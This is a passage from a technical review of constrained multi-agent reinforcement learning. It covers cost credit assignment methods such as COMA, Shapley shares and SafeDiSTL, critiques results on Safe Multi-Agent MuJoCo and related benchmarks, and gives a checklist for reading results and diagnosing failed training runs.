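COMA, from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), makes the comparison without extra simulations or a default action. It trains a central critic on joint actions and compares the agent's action with the average over that agent's own policy, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. With a cost critic $Q_C$, the advantage becomes

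$$A_C^i(s,\mathbf a) = Q_C(s,\mathbf a) - \sum_{b}\pi^i(b|s)\,Q_C(s,b,\mathbf a^{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf a^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose two cars each enter a junction half the time and crash if both enter. When both have entered, $Q_C$ is 1 and the average over car 1's choices is 0.5, so entering has a cost advantage of $+0.5$. When car 2 has waited, both terms are 0 and car 1 receives no penalty for entering. The subtracted average doesn't depend on the action the agent actually took, so it reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

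COMA depends on the critic's estimates for actions the agent didn't take. If robots almost always brake near an obstacle, the critic has little data on what happens when they don't. For continuous actions, such as forces, the sum over actions becomes an integral, which the software has to approximate.

#### When two agents are involved

Even exact comparisons can be misleading when the cost depends on how two agents' actions combine. The table assumes that both agents acted and the team incurred a cost of 1. Each agent's difference is how much the cost would have fallen if that agent alone had not acted.

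| Situation | Cost if only A acts | Cost if only B acts | Difference for A and B | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars crash only if both enter | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either robot's push is enough to drive a package into a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Only A's action matters | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Either car could have prevented the crash, so each gets a difference of 1, although there was only one crash. Each number is correct if only that car changes its policy. If both change at once, both wait and neither gets across. Updating the cars in turn avoids this if the second car's cost estimate accounts for the first car's new policy. IsCPO's estimate does this, but MACPO's does not.

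The two robots have the opposite problem. Neither could have kept the package off the wall by stopping alone, so both get a difference of 0 and neither learns to stop. COMA gives a robot a signal only when the other doesn't push, which is one sample in a hundred if each pushes 99% of the time.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among agents by averaging each agent's contribution over all the groups it could join. If $v(S)$ is the cost when only the agents in group $S$ act, agent $i$'s share is

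$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) states that an agent contributing nothing gets a share of zero, agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and the shares add up to the total. In the table, they add up to 1 in every row.

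Calculating exact Shapley shares requires the cost of every possible group of agents, which means 8 groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. Many of these groups never occur in training, so a network has to estimate their costs. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the unstable training of existing Shapley methods to the need to learn so many group values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) approximates the shares by removing one agent at a time. This is the same as the difference reward, so it gives the two cars shares of 1 and 1 instead of the Shapley shares of 0.5 and 0.5.

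Even exact Shapley shares can be a poor training signal. The cars and the robots in the table have the same shares, but only one car has to change, while both robots do. The shares also understate what one car can achieve, since a car that waits lowers its own share by 0.5 but the team's cost by 1. A higher multiplier can't correct this if some violations involve one agent and others involve two, because a robot would still treat a collision with another robot as half as bad as a bump into a shelf, although both cost the team 1.

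### SafeDiSTL: dividing cost by influence

SafeDiSTL, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in October 2026, also produces shares that preserve the total, but it calculates them from derivatives and doesn't need to evaluate groups. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes the shared limit in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. An example is "always keep the package at least 0.02 m from every obstacle".
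2. After each episode, the algorithm computes the robustness, which for this type of requirement is the smallest safety margin at any time. If the package comes 0.03 m too close at worst, the robustness is $-0.03$ and the episode cost is 0.03. The algorithm charges this cost step by step, as increases in the running maximum.
3. The algorithm differentiates the robustness through the simulator's equations of motion with respect to every agent's action at every step. The length of the resulting vector is the agent's sensitivity $z_{i,t}$ at that step.
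4. At each step, it divides the sensitivities by their sum to get weights $w_{i,t}$ that add up to 1. If all the sensitivities are practically zero, the weights are equal.
5. It charges agent $i$ the allocated cost $N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $\Delta c_t$ is the increase in the running maximum.
6. Each agent trains on the usual penalised advantage, with its allocated cost in place of the shared one. The multiplier follows the average episode cost before allocation.

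Suppose the running maximum rises by 0.6 and the three agents' sensitivities are 3, 1 and 1. The weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the allocated costs are

$$3\times0.6\times0.6 = 1.08,\qquad 3\times0.6\times0.2=0.36,\qquad 3\times0.6\times0.2=0.36.$$

Their mean is 0.6, the original increment. With equal weights, every agent would get 0.6, the full shared cost. The multiplier uses the original cost, so dividing the cost among agents can't make the team look safer than it is.

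An exact minimum depends on only one moment, so its derivative would be zero at other times, even for near misses. SafeDiSTL differentiates a smooth version instead. With a smoothing constant of 10, a margin of 0.1 gets 73% of the derivative and a margin of 0.2 gets 27%. SafeDiSTL uses the smooth version only to compute the weights, not the cost.

#### Where the weights mislead

The weights come from the step when the cost rises, which may be well after the mistake. Suppose robot 1 shoves the package towards an obstacle at step 10 and moves away, and the package hits the obstacle at step 20. Robot 1's sensitivity is high at step 10, but the cost doesn't rise then, so its weight is multiplied by zero. By step 20, robot 1 no longer touches the package, so the whole cost is assigned to the other two robots. The critics can pass this cost back to those robots' earlier actions but not to robot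 1's.

Sensitivity also measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle may get the largest share of the cost. This doesn't necessarily discourage the push. If the push reduces the increment from 1 to 0.6 and the robot's weight stays at 0.6, its allocated cost falls from 1.8 to 1.08, which encourages it to keep pushing.

Problems arise when an action changes the weights. Suppose the robot lets go, the increment rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the sensitivities become 0, 1 and 1. The robot's own cost falls from 1.08 to 0 while the team's cost rises, so training can reward the robot for letting go. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost doesn't make the policy gradient unbiased, and they propose direction as a topic for future work.

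The method also needs a differentiable simulator, which is hard to build for tasks with many contacts. The transport test used a smoothed contact model. As a fallback, Zheng and colleagues suggest finite differences, which involves changing an action slightly, rerunning the simulator and measuring the change in robustness. With three robots and two force components each, this takes six extra runs per step, or 3,000 for a 500-step episode. But only steps at which the running maximum rises need weights, so an episode with ten such steps takes 60 extra runs.

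#### What it achieved

Zheng and colleagues trained every method with six seeds and the same number of simulation steps, then tested each policy on 128 to 1,000 starting positions, depending on the task. For transport and navigation, the table gives the percentage of episodes that reached the goal without a violation. For traffic, they report completed trips only relative to MAPPO. The equal split uses the same peak cost as SafeDiSTL.

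| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal split | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 8.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Connected navigation | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 2.6% | 43.9% |
| Traffic, trips relative to MAPPO | 100% | 47.6% | 42.5% | 78.6% | 71.4% |

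In transport, the abstract's figure of 1.6 to 5.1 times the safe-success rate compares SafeDiSTL with MAPPO-Lagrangian. The lower figure comes from the test with three obstacles, where SafeDiSTL's rate was only 3.5%, against 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. SafeDiSTL had fewer violation-free episodes in that test, 17.4% against 21.2%. The "11.1%" improvement in navigation is a difference in percentage points. In traffic, the 50–68% gain in throughput is relative to MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and all three methods almost eliminated the time above the limit.

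These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing the cost. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian used step costs and separate policies, while SafeDiSTL used peak cost and one shared policy. MAPPO-Lagrangian also reset its multipliers at every turn. The equal split is a fairer comparison, and SafeDiSTL has a large advantage over it in transport and navigation. Other versions of the equal split did better, but the best reached only 5.6% with one obstacle and 12.0% in navigation. With just three or four agents, noise from teammates is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the results fit the deadlock explanation better.

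On the traffic task, the equal split completed 10% more trips than SafeDiSTL and spent only slightly more time above the limit (0.5% of MAPPO's time, compared with 0.3% for SafeDiSTL). Unequal shares may not have helped because a vehicle adds the same amount to congestion in the core whichever region it comes from. An equal split is therefore worth trying before building a differentiable simulator.

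### Charging only the agents that interact

If a cost is a sum of local events, the designer can assign each event's cost only to the agents involved. A collision between robots 1 and 2 then adds no noise to robot 3's training. This assignment still doesn't identify which of the two robots should have given way, so they have to choose their actions together.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses a coordination graph to find which agents caused a violation. The graph links agents whose actions jointly affect part of the reward or cost. The paper's method, CG-CMARL, links every pair of agents. A single network shared by all pairs predicts the reward and the cost for each pair's joint actions, and the method then uses the multiplier to combine the two predictions.

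Each agent belongs to several pairs, and its best action may differ from pair to pair. The agents resolve these conflicts with Max-Sum, in which they exchange messages about the best total each action could lead to. With 25 actions per agent, ten agents have about $10^{14}$ joint actions, but Max-Sum considers only 625 combinations for each of the 45 pairs. The result is approximate when the graph contains loops, as it does here with three or more agents.

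The method assumes that an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. This assumption holds in the test environment because agents pass through each other when they collide. It fails when one robot can knock another into a third, and in package transport, where all the robots move the same object. If an event depends on the combined actions of three agents, the designer has to use groups of three, each with 15,625 joint actions.

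#### What the local multipliers do

Each agent adjusts its own multiplier according to its own collisions, but the team averages the multipliers before choosing actions, so an agent that collides often gets no stronger penalty than the others. Unless a multiplier reaches zero or its cap, the average changes exactly as a single multiplier driven by the agents' average cost would. The experiments also set the collision limit to zero. The multipliers can therefore rise but never fall, because no agent can have fewer than zero collisions.

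During testing, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues replace the learned multipliers with a range of fixed values, so one trained model can offer several trade-offs between reward and cost. This is useful to a designer who hasn't settled on a budget. But the results provide little evidence about the local multipliers, which influenced only the data the agents collected in training.

The convergence theorem assumes strong duality, which independent policies don't guarantee. The A–B game from the previous section meets the theorem's structural conditions but still has a duality gap. The cost predictions also describe agents that maximise reward alone, so, as the paper acknowledges, the guarantees don't strictly cover the policy the team executes.

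#### Results on navigation

In the tests, agents had to cover as many landmarks as possible without colliding. The table shows averages over two seeds. DCG is a coordination-graph method without cost limits.

| Agents | Method | Landmarks covered | Colliding pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | CG-CMARL, multiplier 0.2 | 46.2% | 0.0037 |
| 3 | DCG, best coverage | 24.2% | 0.0322 |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, fewest collisions | 10.0% | 0.0067 |
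| 10 | CG-CMARL, multiplier 1 | 21.8% | 0.0534 |
| 10 | CG-CMARL, multiplier 2 | 12.2% | 0.0343 |
| 10 | MAPPO, fewest collisions | 17.4% | 0.0387 |
| 10 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 12.6% | 0.0247 |

With three agents, CG-CMARL clearly outperforms the baselines, although the paper's text gives a coverage of 70–82% and its table at most 47.6%. With ten agents, MAPPO-Lagrangian covered slightly more landmarks than CG-CMARL with a multiplier of 2 and had fewer collisions, which contradicts the claim that CG-CMARL dominates every baseline. However, MAPPO-Lagrangian's coverage has a standard deviation of 12 points, so two seeds are too few to tell which method is better at that size.

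The paper also reports that at a multiplier of 1, the collision rate per pair is almost the same for three agents as for ten. The agents' radius shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.05 as the team grows, which helps explain this because it cuts the chance that two randomly placed agents overlap by about 60%. The result is also hard to interpret because the same multiplier puts much less weight on collisions in the larger team. The reward for each agent's coverage enters every pair that includes the agent, so it counts twice with three agents and nine times with ten, while each collision counts once.

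### Large populations of interchangeable agents

In a busy port or road network, often only the number of vehicles in each place matters, not which vehicles they are. Ling, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population*, show that standard Lagrangian methods perform poorly for constrained teams of this kind because they don't identify which agents contribute most to a violation. Their method, fictitious MARL, is designed to find those agents and change their behaviour while still optimising the main objective. In tests on ship traffic and vehicle routing, it reduced violations and needed much less data than the best earlier methods.

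Agents of the same type in the same situation have the same effect, so the method can work with counts of agents, much as mean-field methods work with distributions. *Credit Assignment For Collective Multiagent RL With Global Rewards* had already developed difference rewards for such populations, without cost limits. Zheng and colleagues point out that counts can't describe the package task, where the cost depends on the exact positions of particular robots.

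How the designer defines the cost matters even more in a large population. Suppose 60 ships enter a zone that may hold 50. If the cost is 1 whenever the zone is over its limit, removing one ship leaves the cost at 1, so every ship gets a difference of 0. If the cost is the number of excess ships, removing any ship lowers it from 10 to 9, so every ship gets a difference of 1. The second cost is better because the ships can learn from it. But the differences add up to 60 for an excess of 10, and if all the ships respond by staying out, the zone empties. Small policy updates avoid this by making each ship slightly less likely to enter, until about 50 do.

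## Testing on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo

Researchers have tested MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and their successors mostly on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo (Safe MAMuJoCo), a set of simulated robots whose joints are divided among the agents. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian usually bring the cost close to zero there. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents share one body and one cost, and a robot that barely moves can also keep its cost near zero.

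### The robots and their labels

Gu and colleagues built Safe MAMuJoCo by adding walls and moving obstacles to Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of cooperative tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They kept the original reward, which depends mainly on how fast the robot moves forward, and added a cost of 1 for every unsafe step.

| Robot | Body | Versions | A step is unsafe if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Four legs, eight joints | 2x4, 2x4d, 4x2, 8x1 | The torso is within 1.8 m of a wall, or the robot topples |
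| ManyAgent Ant | A chain of ant-like segments | 2x3, 3x2, 6x1, 2x4, 4x2, 8x1 | Same as Ant |
| HalfCheetah | Two legs, six joints | 2x3, 3x2, 6x1 | The torso is within 9 m of a moving bomb |
| Couple HalfCheetah | Two linked HalfCheetahs | p1p, 4x3 | Same as HalfCheetah |

A label such as 2x4 gives the number of agents and then the number of joints each one controls. In Ant 2x4, two agents control four joints each, which make up two legs, and in Ant 8x1, eight agents control one joint each. The "d" in 2x4d means each agent's two legs are diagonally opposite. For ManyAgent Ant, the second number counts body segments, each with a pair of legs. In the p1p version of Couple HalfCheetah, each agent controls one of the two robots.

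The ants run along corridors 9 to 12 m wide, some of which bend at 30 degrees. In a 9 m corridor, the margins along the walls leave a safe strip 5.4 m wide for the torso. An ant counts as toppled if its torso is below 0.2 m or above 1.0 m. HalfCheetah also runs in a corridor, but it incurs cost only from the bombs.

The published cost formulas for these tasks contain mistakes, so anyone who rebuilds the tasks should test the cost function on a few known positions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues describe the rules correctly in words but reverse them in their formula, which assigns a cost to an ant walking upright in the middle of the corridor. Gu and colleagues write the distance to a bomb using y-coordinates, while *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses x, the direction in which the robot runs.

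### One cost for the whole body

For the ants, the cost at step $t$ is

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0.2 \le z_{t+1} \le 1.0 \text{ and } |x_{t+1} - x_{\text{wall}}| \ge 1.8,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the torso's height and $x$ its position across the corridor. Nothing in this formula refers to a particular agent, so all the agents that move one body get the same cost for the same event. The torso's next position also depends on every agent's action. MACPO's theory assumes own costs, but this is really a shared cost under another name.

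An engineer can check whether the agents share a single cost by steering the robot into a wall and printing each agent's cost at every step. If the costs are identical, the agents share one limit, however many critics and budgets the code creates.

In MACPO, each agent checks its own policy update against the whole unused cost budget. On Ant 8x1, which has eight agents, eight updates that each just fit the budget could together raise the cost by eight times the unused amount.

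The shared cost also limits what the benchmark can test. Because the agents have no separate budgets, no agent can use up another's, and a method gains nothing from tracking each agent's costs separately. Every agent can also move the torso, so the benchmark never produces the worst case for MACPO's cost bound, in which an agent incurs a cost it can't influence.

### The original experiment

Gu and colleagues trained teams on three versions each of Ant, ManyAgent Ant and HalfCheetah, with five seeds per method and episodes of 1,000 steps. They set very small cost limits for MACPO. The table shows how many unsafe steps per episode each limit allows if the cost is steady.

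| Robot | MACPO's budget | Unsafe steps if the budget is undiscounted | Unsafe steps if it is discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The formal constraint is on discounted cost, so the last column would be the right one to use. Even by that column, an ant has to be safe 99.8% of the time. Gu and colleagues list these cost limits only for MACPO, so it isn't clear whether MAPPO-Lagrangian had the same ones.

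MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both reached a cost of about zero on all nine tasks, while IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO kept violating the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO on any task.

On the Ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian also achieved higher reward than MAPPO, which has no cost limit. A cost limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so this result must come from a difference in training. Unlike MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents in turn, as HAPPO does, so HAPPO is the better baseline for measuring how much the limit reduces reward.

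Gu and colleagues also tested ManyAgent Ant in a 12 m corridor with bends, with a budget of 10. They report that only MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian learned to respect the limit. However, in the demonstration videos for this task, MAPPO-Lagrangian behaves unsafely with the 2x3 robot, while MACPO behaves safely. A video of one unsafe run doesn't contradict the reported result, because a team can meet its budget on average and still have bad episodes.

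### Later results with obstacles

Zhao, Yang and colleagues used much looser budgets when they tested MAFOCOPS in 2023. They ran standard methods for a million steps, measured the cost, and set the budget at half that cost. This gave budgets of 50 for most Ant tasks, 30 for HalfCheetah, and 25 or 80 for ManyAgent Ant, compared with 0.2, 5 and 1 in the original experiment. Rewards on the same task, such as Ant 2x4, therefore can't be compared between the two papers.

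With five seeds and 10 million steps per task, all three constrained methods met these budgets, judging by the median seed. MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. On HalfCheetah it ended level with the other two but learned faster. The paper shows the main comparison as curves, but it gives MAFOCOPS's final scores on four tasks as fractions of HAPPO's:

| Task | Budget | Reward relative to HAPPO | Cost relative to HAPPO |
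|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 50 | 96% | 9% |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 30 | 67% | 5% |
| ManyAgent Ant 2x3 | 25 | 95% | 9% |
| ManyAgent Ant 2x4 | 80 | 80% | 17% |

On Ant 2x4, avoiding the walls reduced the robot's cost by 91% and its reward by only 4%. The loss was larger on HalfCheetah, where reward fell by a third because the bombs are in the robot's path.

MAPPO-Lagrangian needed a different coefficient for each group of tasks, from 0.38 for Ant to 0.59 for ManyAgent Ant 2x3, while MACPO and MAFOCOPS used the same settings throughout. One would expect this if the multiplier barely moves from its starting value. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), which tests on HalfCheetah 2x3 and Couple HalfCheetah 4x3, also suggests this. It reports that 0.003 was the smallest multiplier learning rate at which MAPPO-Lagrangian didn't ignore the safety constraint.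 Gu and colleagues published a rate of 0.001.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues also measured training speed on the same graphics card. The times below are for 10 million steps at those speeds.

| Task | MACPO, steps per second | MAFOCOPS, steps per second | MACPO, hours | MAFOCOPS, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 218 | 270 | 13 | 10 |
| Ant 4x2 | 130 | 160 | 21 | 17 |
| Ant 8x1 | 73 | 115 | 38 | 24 |

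The robot is the same in all three rows, so the slowdown comes from the number of agents. MAFOCOPS slows down too, because it also updates the agents one at a time. MAFOCOPS saves little memory, at most 13 MiB.

*Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* also tests its method, Scal-MAPPO-L, on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. It concludes that local information is enough for agents to improve reward and meet the cost limits, although teams this small are a weak test of that.

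Some newer papers change the tasks. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* lets the time between actions vary and rescales the reward to match. If the time between actions halves, an agent near a wall takes twice as many unsafe steps per second, so a limit on unsafe steps has to double to permit the same behaviour.

### Results with a speed limit

The multi-agent tasks in Safety-Gymnasium use similar robots and the same kind of label, such as "Ant 2x4", but have no walls or bombs. Instead, the robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it moves faster than a set speed. This cost conflicts directly with the reward, which is for moving fast. Results from these tasks don't belong in the same ranking as results from the obstacle tasks, even when the labels match.

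In 2023, Ji and colleagues published scores for SafePO's versions of the methods, with a cost limit of 25 on every task. Each cell gives reward and then cost, averaged over several seeds. In the Humanoid task, one agent controls nine joints and the other controls eight.

| Task | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 4,260; 894 | 5,369; 978 | 2,423; 0.0 | 2,169; 3.4 |
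| Ant 4x2 | 4,309; 950 | 4,613; 859 | 2,171; 0.0 | 2,172; 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 5,058; 976 | 5,606; 943 | 1,751; 0.3 | 2,470; 32.1 |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 5,062; 981 | 5,541; 944 | 1,439; 0.6 | 1,831; 9.3 |
| Hopper 3x1 | 2,115; 565 | 2,208; 551 | 1,002; 0.0 | 461; 25.8 |
| Humanoid 9\|8 | 975; 159 | 2,718; 430 | 527; 21.0 | 512; 32.5 |
| Swimmer 2x1 | 40; 102 | 52; 267 | 28; 59.7 | −4; 20.8 |
| Walker2d 2x3 | 2,691; 575 | 4,183; 842 | 1,619; 0.3 | 714; 30.2 |

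MACPO, the method with "hard" limits, exceeded the cost limit on four of the eight tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded it only on Swimmer, where its cost was more than twice the limit. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms stayed within the limit on the velocity tasks, which is inconsistent with these results. Their shorter summary table leaves out Swimmer, so anyone reading only that table would conclude that MAPPO-Lagrangian always stayed within the limit.

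On six tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was below 1 although the budget was 25. A multiplier that follows the budget should keep falling until the robot's cost reaches the budget or the robot gains nothing from more speed. The published settings may explain why it didn't. They list a starting multiplier of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.78, which look swapped, since 0.78 is the coefficient in Gu and colleagues' settings. If the multiplier really started at 0.78 with a learning rate of 0.00001, then under Algorithm 3's update even the highest possible cost would raise it by only about 0.05 in 1,000 rounds of five steps, so the robots would have trained with a nearly fixed penalty.

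Ji and colleagues also trained single agents that control the whole body. With PPO-Lagrangian, one agent earned 3,222 on Ant and 3,025 on HalfCheetah within the same budget, more than any of the constrained teams. On Humanoid, the single agent earned 6,587 and the best constrained team earned 527. Even HAPPO, with no cost limit, earned only 2,718, so the teams' main problem there was learning to walk. The single-agent runs used different settings, so the comparison is rough. But if one controller can run the whole robot, its score helps show how much reward is lost by dividing control among agents.

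#### A rerun in 2026

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2026, *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* reran SafePO's MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and compared them with CA-MAMBA. CA-MAMBA trains the team largely inside a learned simulator and sets a single multiplier from real episodes. The budget was again 25. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds (two for MACPO on HalfCheetah) after a million steps.

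| Task and measure | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | CA-MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4: reward | 268 ± 70 | 439 ± 46 | 1,836 ± 678 |
| Ant 2x4: cost | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 17.4 ± 15.1 |
| Ant 4x2: reward | 374 ± 96 | 562 ± 52 | 1,574 ± 304 |
| Ant 4x2: cost | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.5 ± 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3: reward | 207 ± 26 | 791 ± 66 | 2,527 ± 229 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3: cost | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 16.6 ± 2.0 |

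According to the paper, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian have costs near zero because their robots haven't yet learned to move. A ranking by cost alone would put them first. CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward, and in doing so incurred some cost but stayed under the limit.

After ten times as many steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded CA-MAMBA's earlier reward only on Ant 4x2, with 1,866. On Ant 2x4 it reached no higher than 1,836, compared with the 2023 score of 2,423. The two papers measure reward differently, and the rerun takes its scores from training episodes, so the gap doesn't prove that either paper is wrong. But an engineer whose MAPPO-Lagrangian team gets a reward of 1,800 on Ant 2x4 hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

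Tight cost limits are still hard to meet. CA-MAMBA was also trained with limits of 0.2 to 5, and in one controlled test its multiplier rose too slowly for it to meet the limit. With a step size ten times larger, it met the limit but earned less reward.

### Robot arms and hands

Gu and colleagues also introduced Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite (Safe MARobosuite), in which agents divide control of the joints of Franka robot arms. In Lift and Stack, a step has a cost of 1 if the gripper is within 2 cm of the table. In TwoArmPegInHole, one arm holds a peg and the other holds the hole, and the cost is 1 if the peg goes too far towards the unsafe area. Each agent can control one joint or, in the 2x7 version, a whole arm.

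The paper reports results only for TwoArmPegInHole. With episodes of 2,000 steps and a budget of 30 for MACPO, both constrained methods had costs of almost zero. The 2x7 version is closer to a team of separate robots than any of the Ant tasks, because each agent has its own arm. But the cost still depends on the position of one arm relative to the other, so neither arm has a cost of its own.

Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym simulates two human-like hands and runs on graphics cards. In ShadowHandOver, one hand passes an object to the other, and in ShadowHandReOrientation, the hands rotate two objects. A step has a cost of 1 if a particular finger joint bends too far. Zhao, Yang and colleagues set cost limits of 15 and 110, each a quarter of what standard methods incurred a tenth of the way through training.

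MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer than the others to become safe. In ShadowHandReOrientation, its cost then dropped suddenly and its reward fell sharply. MAFOCOPS had a similar drop, but its reward then improved. MACPO's reward was steadier but ended lower than MAFOCOPS's. MAPPO-Lagrangian's settings may explain part of its trouble. They include starting values of 0.14 and 0.68 and what appear to be multiplier learning rates of 0.0000001 and 0.0000009. At the lower rate, a cost 100 over budget would raise the multiplier by only 0.01 in 1,000 steps.

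### How far the results carry over

Most of these tests use two to six agents, and the obstacle tests use at most eight. That is enough to compare training speeds, but it doesn't show how the methods would perform with fifty agents.

The shared body is a bigger limitation. Agents that share one Ant can't drift apart, block each other or collide, and a bad step affects all of them immediately. *Co2PO* (2026) reran both methods and found costs of about 1 on velocity tasks, but much higher costs on a task in which separate ants walk to goals. In the first version of that task, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was 56 and MACPO's was 76, compared with 78 for MAPPO, which ignores cost.

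Cost budgets near zero make it hard to tell a skilful team from an overly cautious one. A constrained method should earn as much reward as the budget permits, and a budget of 0.2 lets the team accept almost no cost in exchange for reward. A better test is a budget that reduces the team's reward somewhat but still allows it to do the task, such as the limit of 30 in HalfCheetah.

The scores are also averages over episodes. If a robot is safe in 24 episodes and spends 600 steps against a wall in the next, its average cost is 24, within a budget of 25. The binary cost also does not measure severity, since a step 1.7 m from the wall counts the same as a step pressed against it.

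### A checklist for reading a result

1. Find out which event emits the cost. The name of the robot isn't enough, because the same label can refer to walls, bombs or a speed limit.

2. Check the budget, its unit (discounted cost or cost per episode), and whether every method had the same one.

3. Look at the cost of each seed. If a paper gives only a mean $m$ and a sample standard deviation $s$ over $n$ seeds, at least one seed has a cost of $m + s/\sqrt n$ or more. CA-MAMBA's cost of 17.4 ± 15.1 on Ant 2x4 looks safe, but at least one of its three runs had a cost of about 26 or more, over the limit of 25. When its agents acted without messages on HalfCheetah, the cost was 64.4 ± 103.8. As costs can't be negative, one run must have been at about 184 and the other two below 10. The mean describes none of them.

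4. Ask how many episodes exceeded the budget, how bad the worst one was, and how many episodes the score covers. The CA-MAMBA scores cover the last 5,000 steps of training, or about five full episodes per run. If 1% of episodes go badly wrong, a sample of five misses them 95% of the time.

5. Add up the violations during training, especially if any training will take place on real machines. CA-MAMBA's final cost on Ant 2x4 met the limit, but 200,000 steps earlier its average was 83. *SHAPO* (2026), which trains single robots, reports total failures beside the reward for its MuJoCo tasks.

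6. Compare the reward with that of a robot that stands still and that of HAPPO. A constrained team that earns no more than the first has learned nothing useful, whatever its cost.

7. Look for a baseline with a fixed penalty, tuned over several values. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* includes penalties of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. Without such a baseline, there is no evidence that adjusting the multiplier helped. In a StarCraft battle with a limit of zero casualties, CA-MAMBA lost 2.05 units on average with its learned multiplier and 1.75 with the multiplier fixed at 1, with nearly the same win rate. Fixed at 5, it lost every battle.

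8. See whether the cost changes when the budget does. Zhao, Yang and colleagues tried several budgets on the Ant tasks and found that looser ones could bring more reward but also larger swings in cost. If a method's cost stays at zero under every budget, it isn't using the budget at all.

9. Check that the methods had the same amount of data and tuning. A baseline that stops after a million steps may only need more time, and one that gets a new coefficient for every robot has had help that an engineer with a new task won't have.

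## Recognising a failed run and choosing another method

Most failures show up in a few curves from the training log: reward, measured cost per episode, the multipliers and, for MACPO, the share of updates that are recovery steps. An engineer should plot them together, because a skilful team's cost curve can look just like that of a team that has stopped moving.

### Cost that swings around its budget

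If the multiplier moves too far at each update, the cost swings above and below its budget, and the multiplier swings slightly behind it. The warehouse robots, whose budget is 4 bumps, approached it smoothly with a step size of 1. With a step size of 4, they never settle:

| Round | Multiplier | Bumps | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
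| 4 | 16 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

From the third round on, the robots alternate between 6 bumps and 2. The average is exactly 4, so a smoothed cost curve looks perfect, but the policy saved at the end causes either 6 bumps or 2.

Real teams can oscillate even with small multiplier steps, because the multiplier keeps rising while the policy is still responding. The usual remedies are a lower learning rate for the multiplier, more policy updates between its steps, or PID control. If smaller steps shrink the swings, the step size was the cause. If the cost keeps jumping between the same two levels, the problem may have a duality gap, as in the A–B game, and no step size will remove it. The designer can then pick one of several saved checkpoints at random for the whole team in each episode, or use a method without multipliers.

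### A multiplier that doesn't move

A flat multiplier can be harmless or can mean that the cost limit has no effect. The measured cost helps to distinguish the cases:

| Multiplier | Measured cost | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below budget | The limit doesn't restrict the team | Nothing |
| 0 | Above budget | The critic underestimates cost, or the budget is in another unit | Update the multiplier from measured episode cost |
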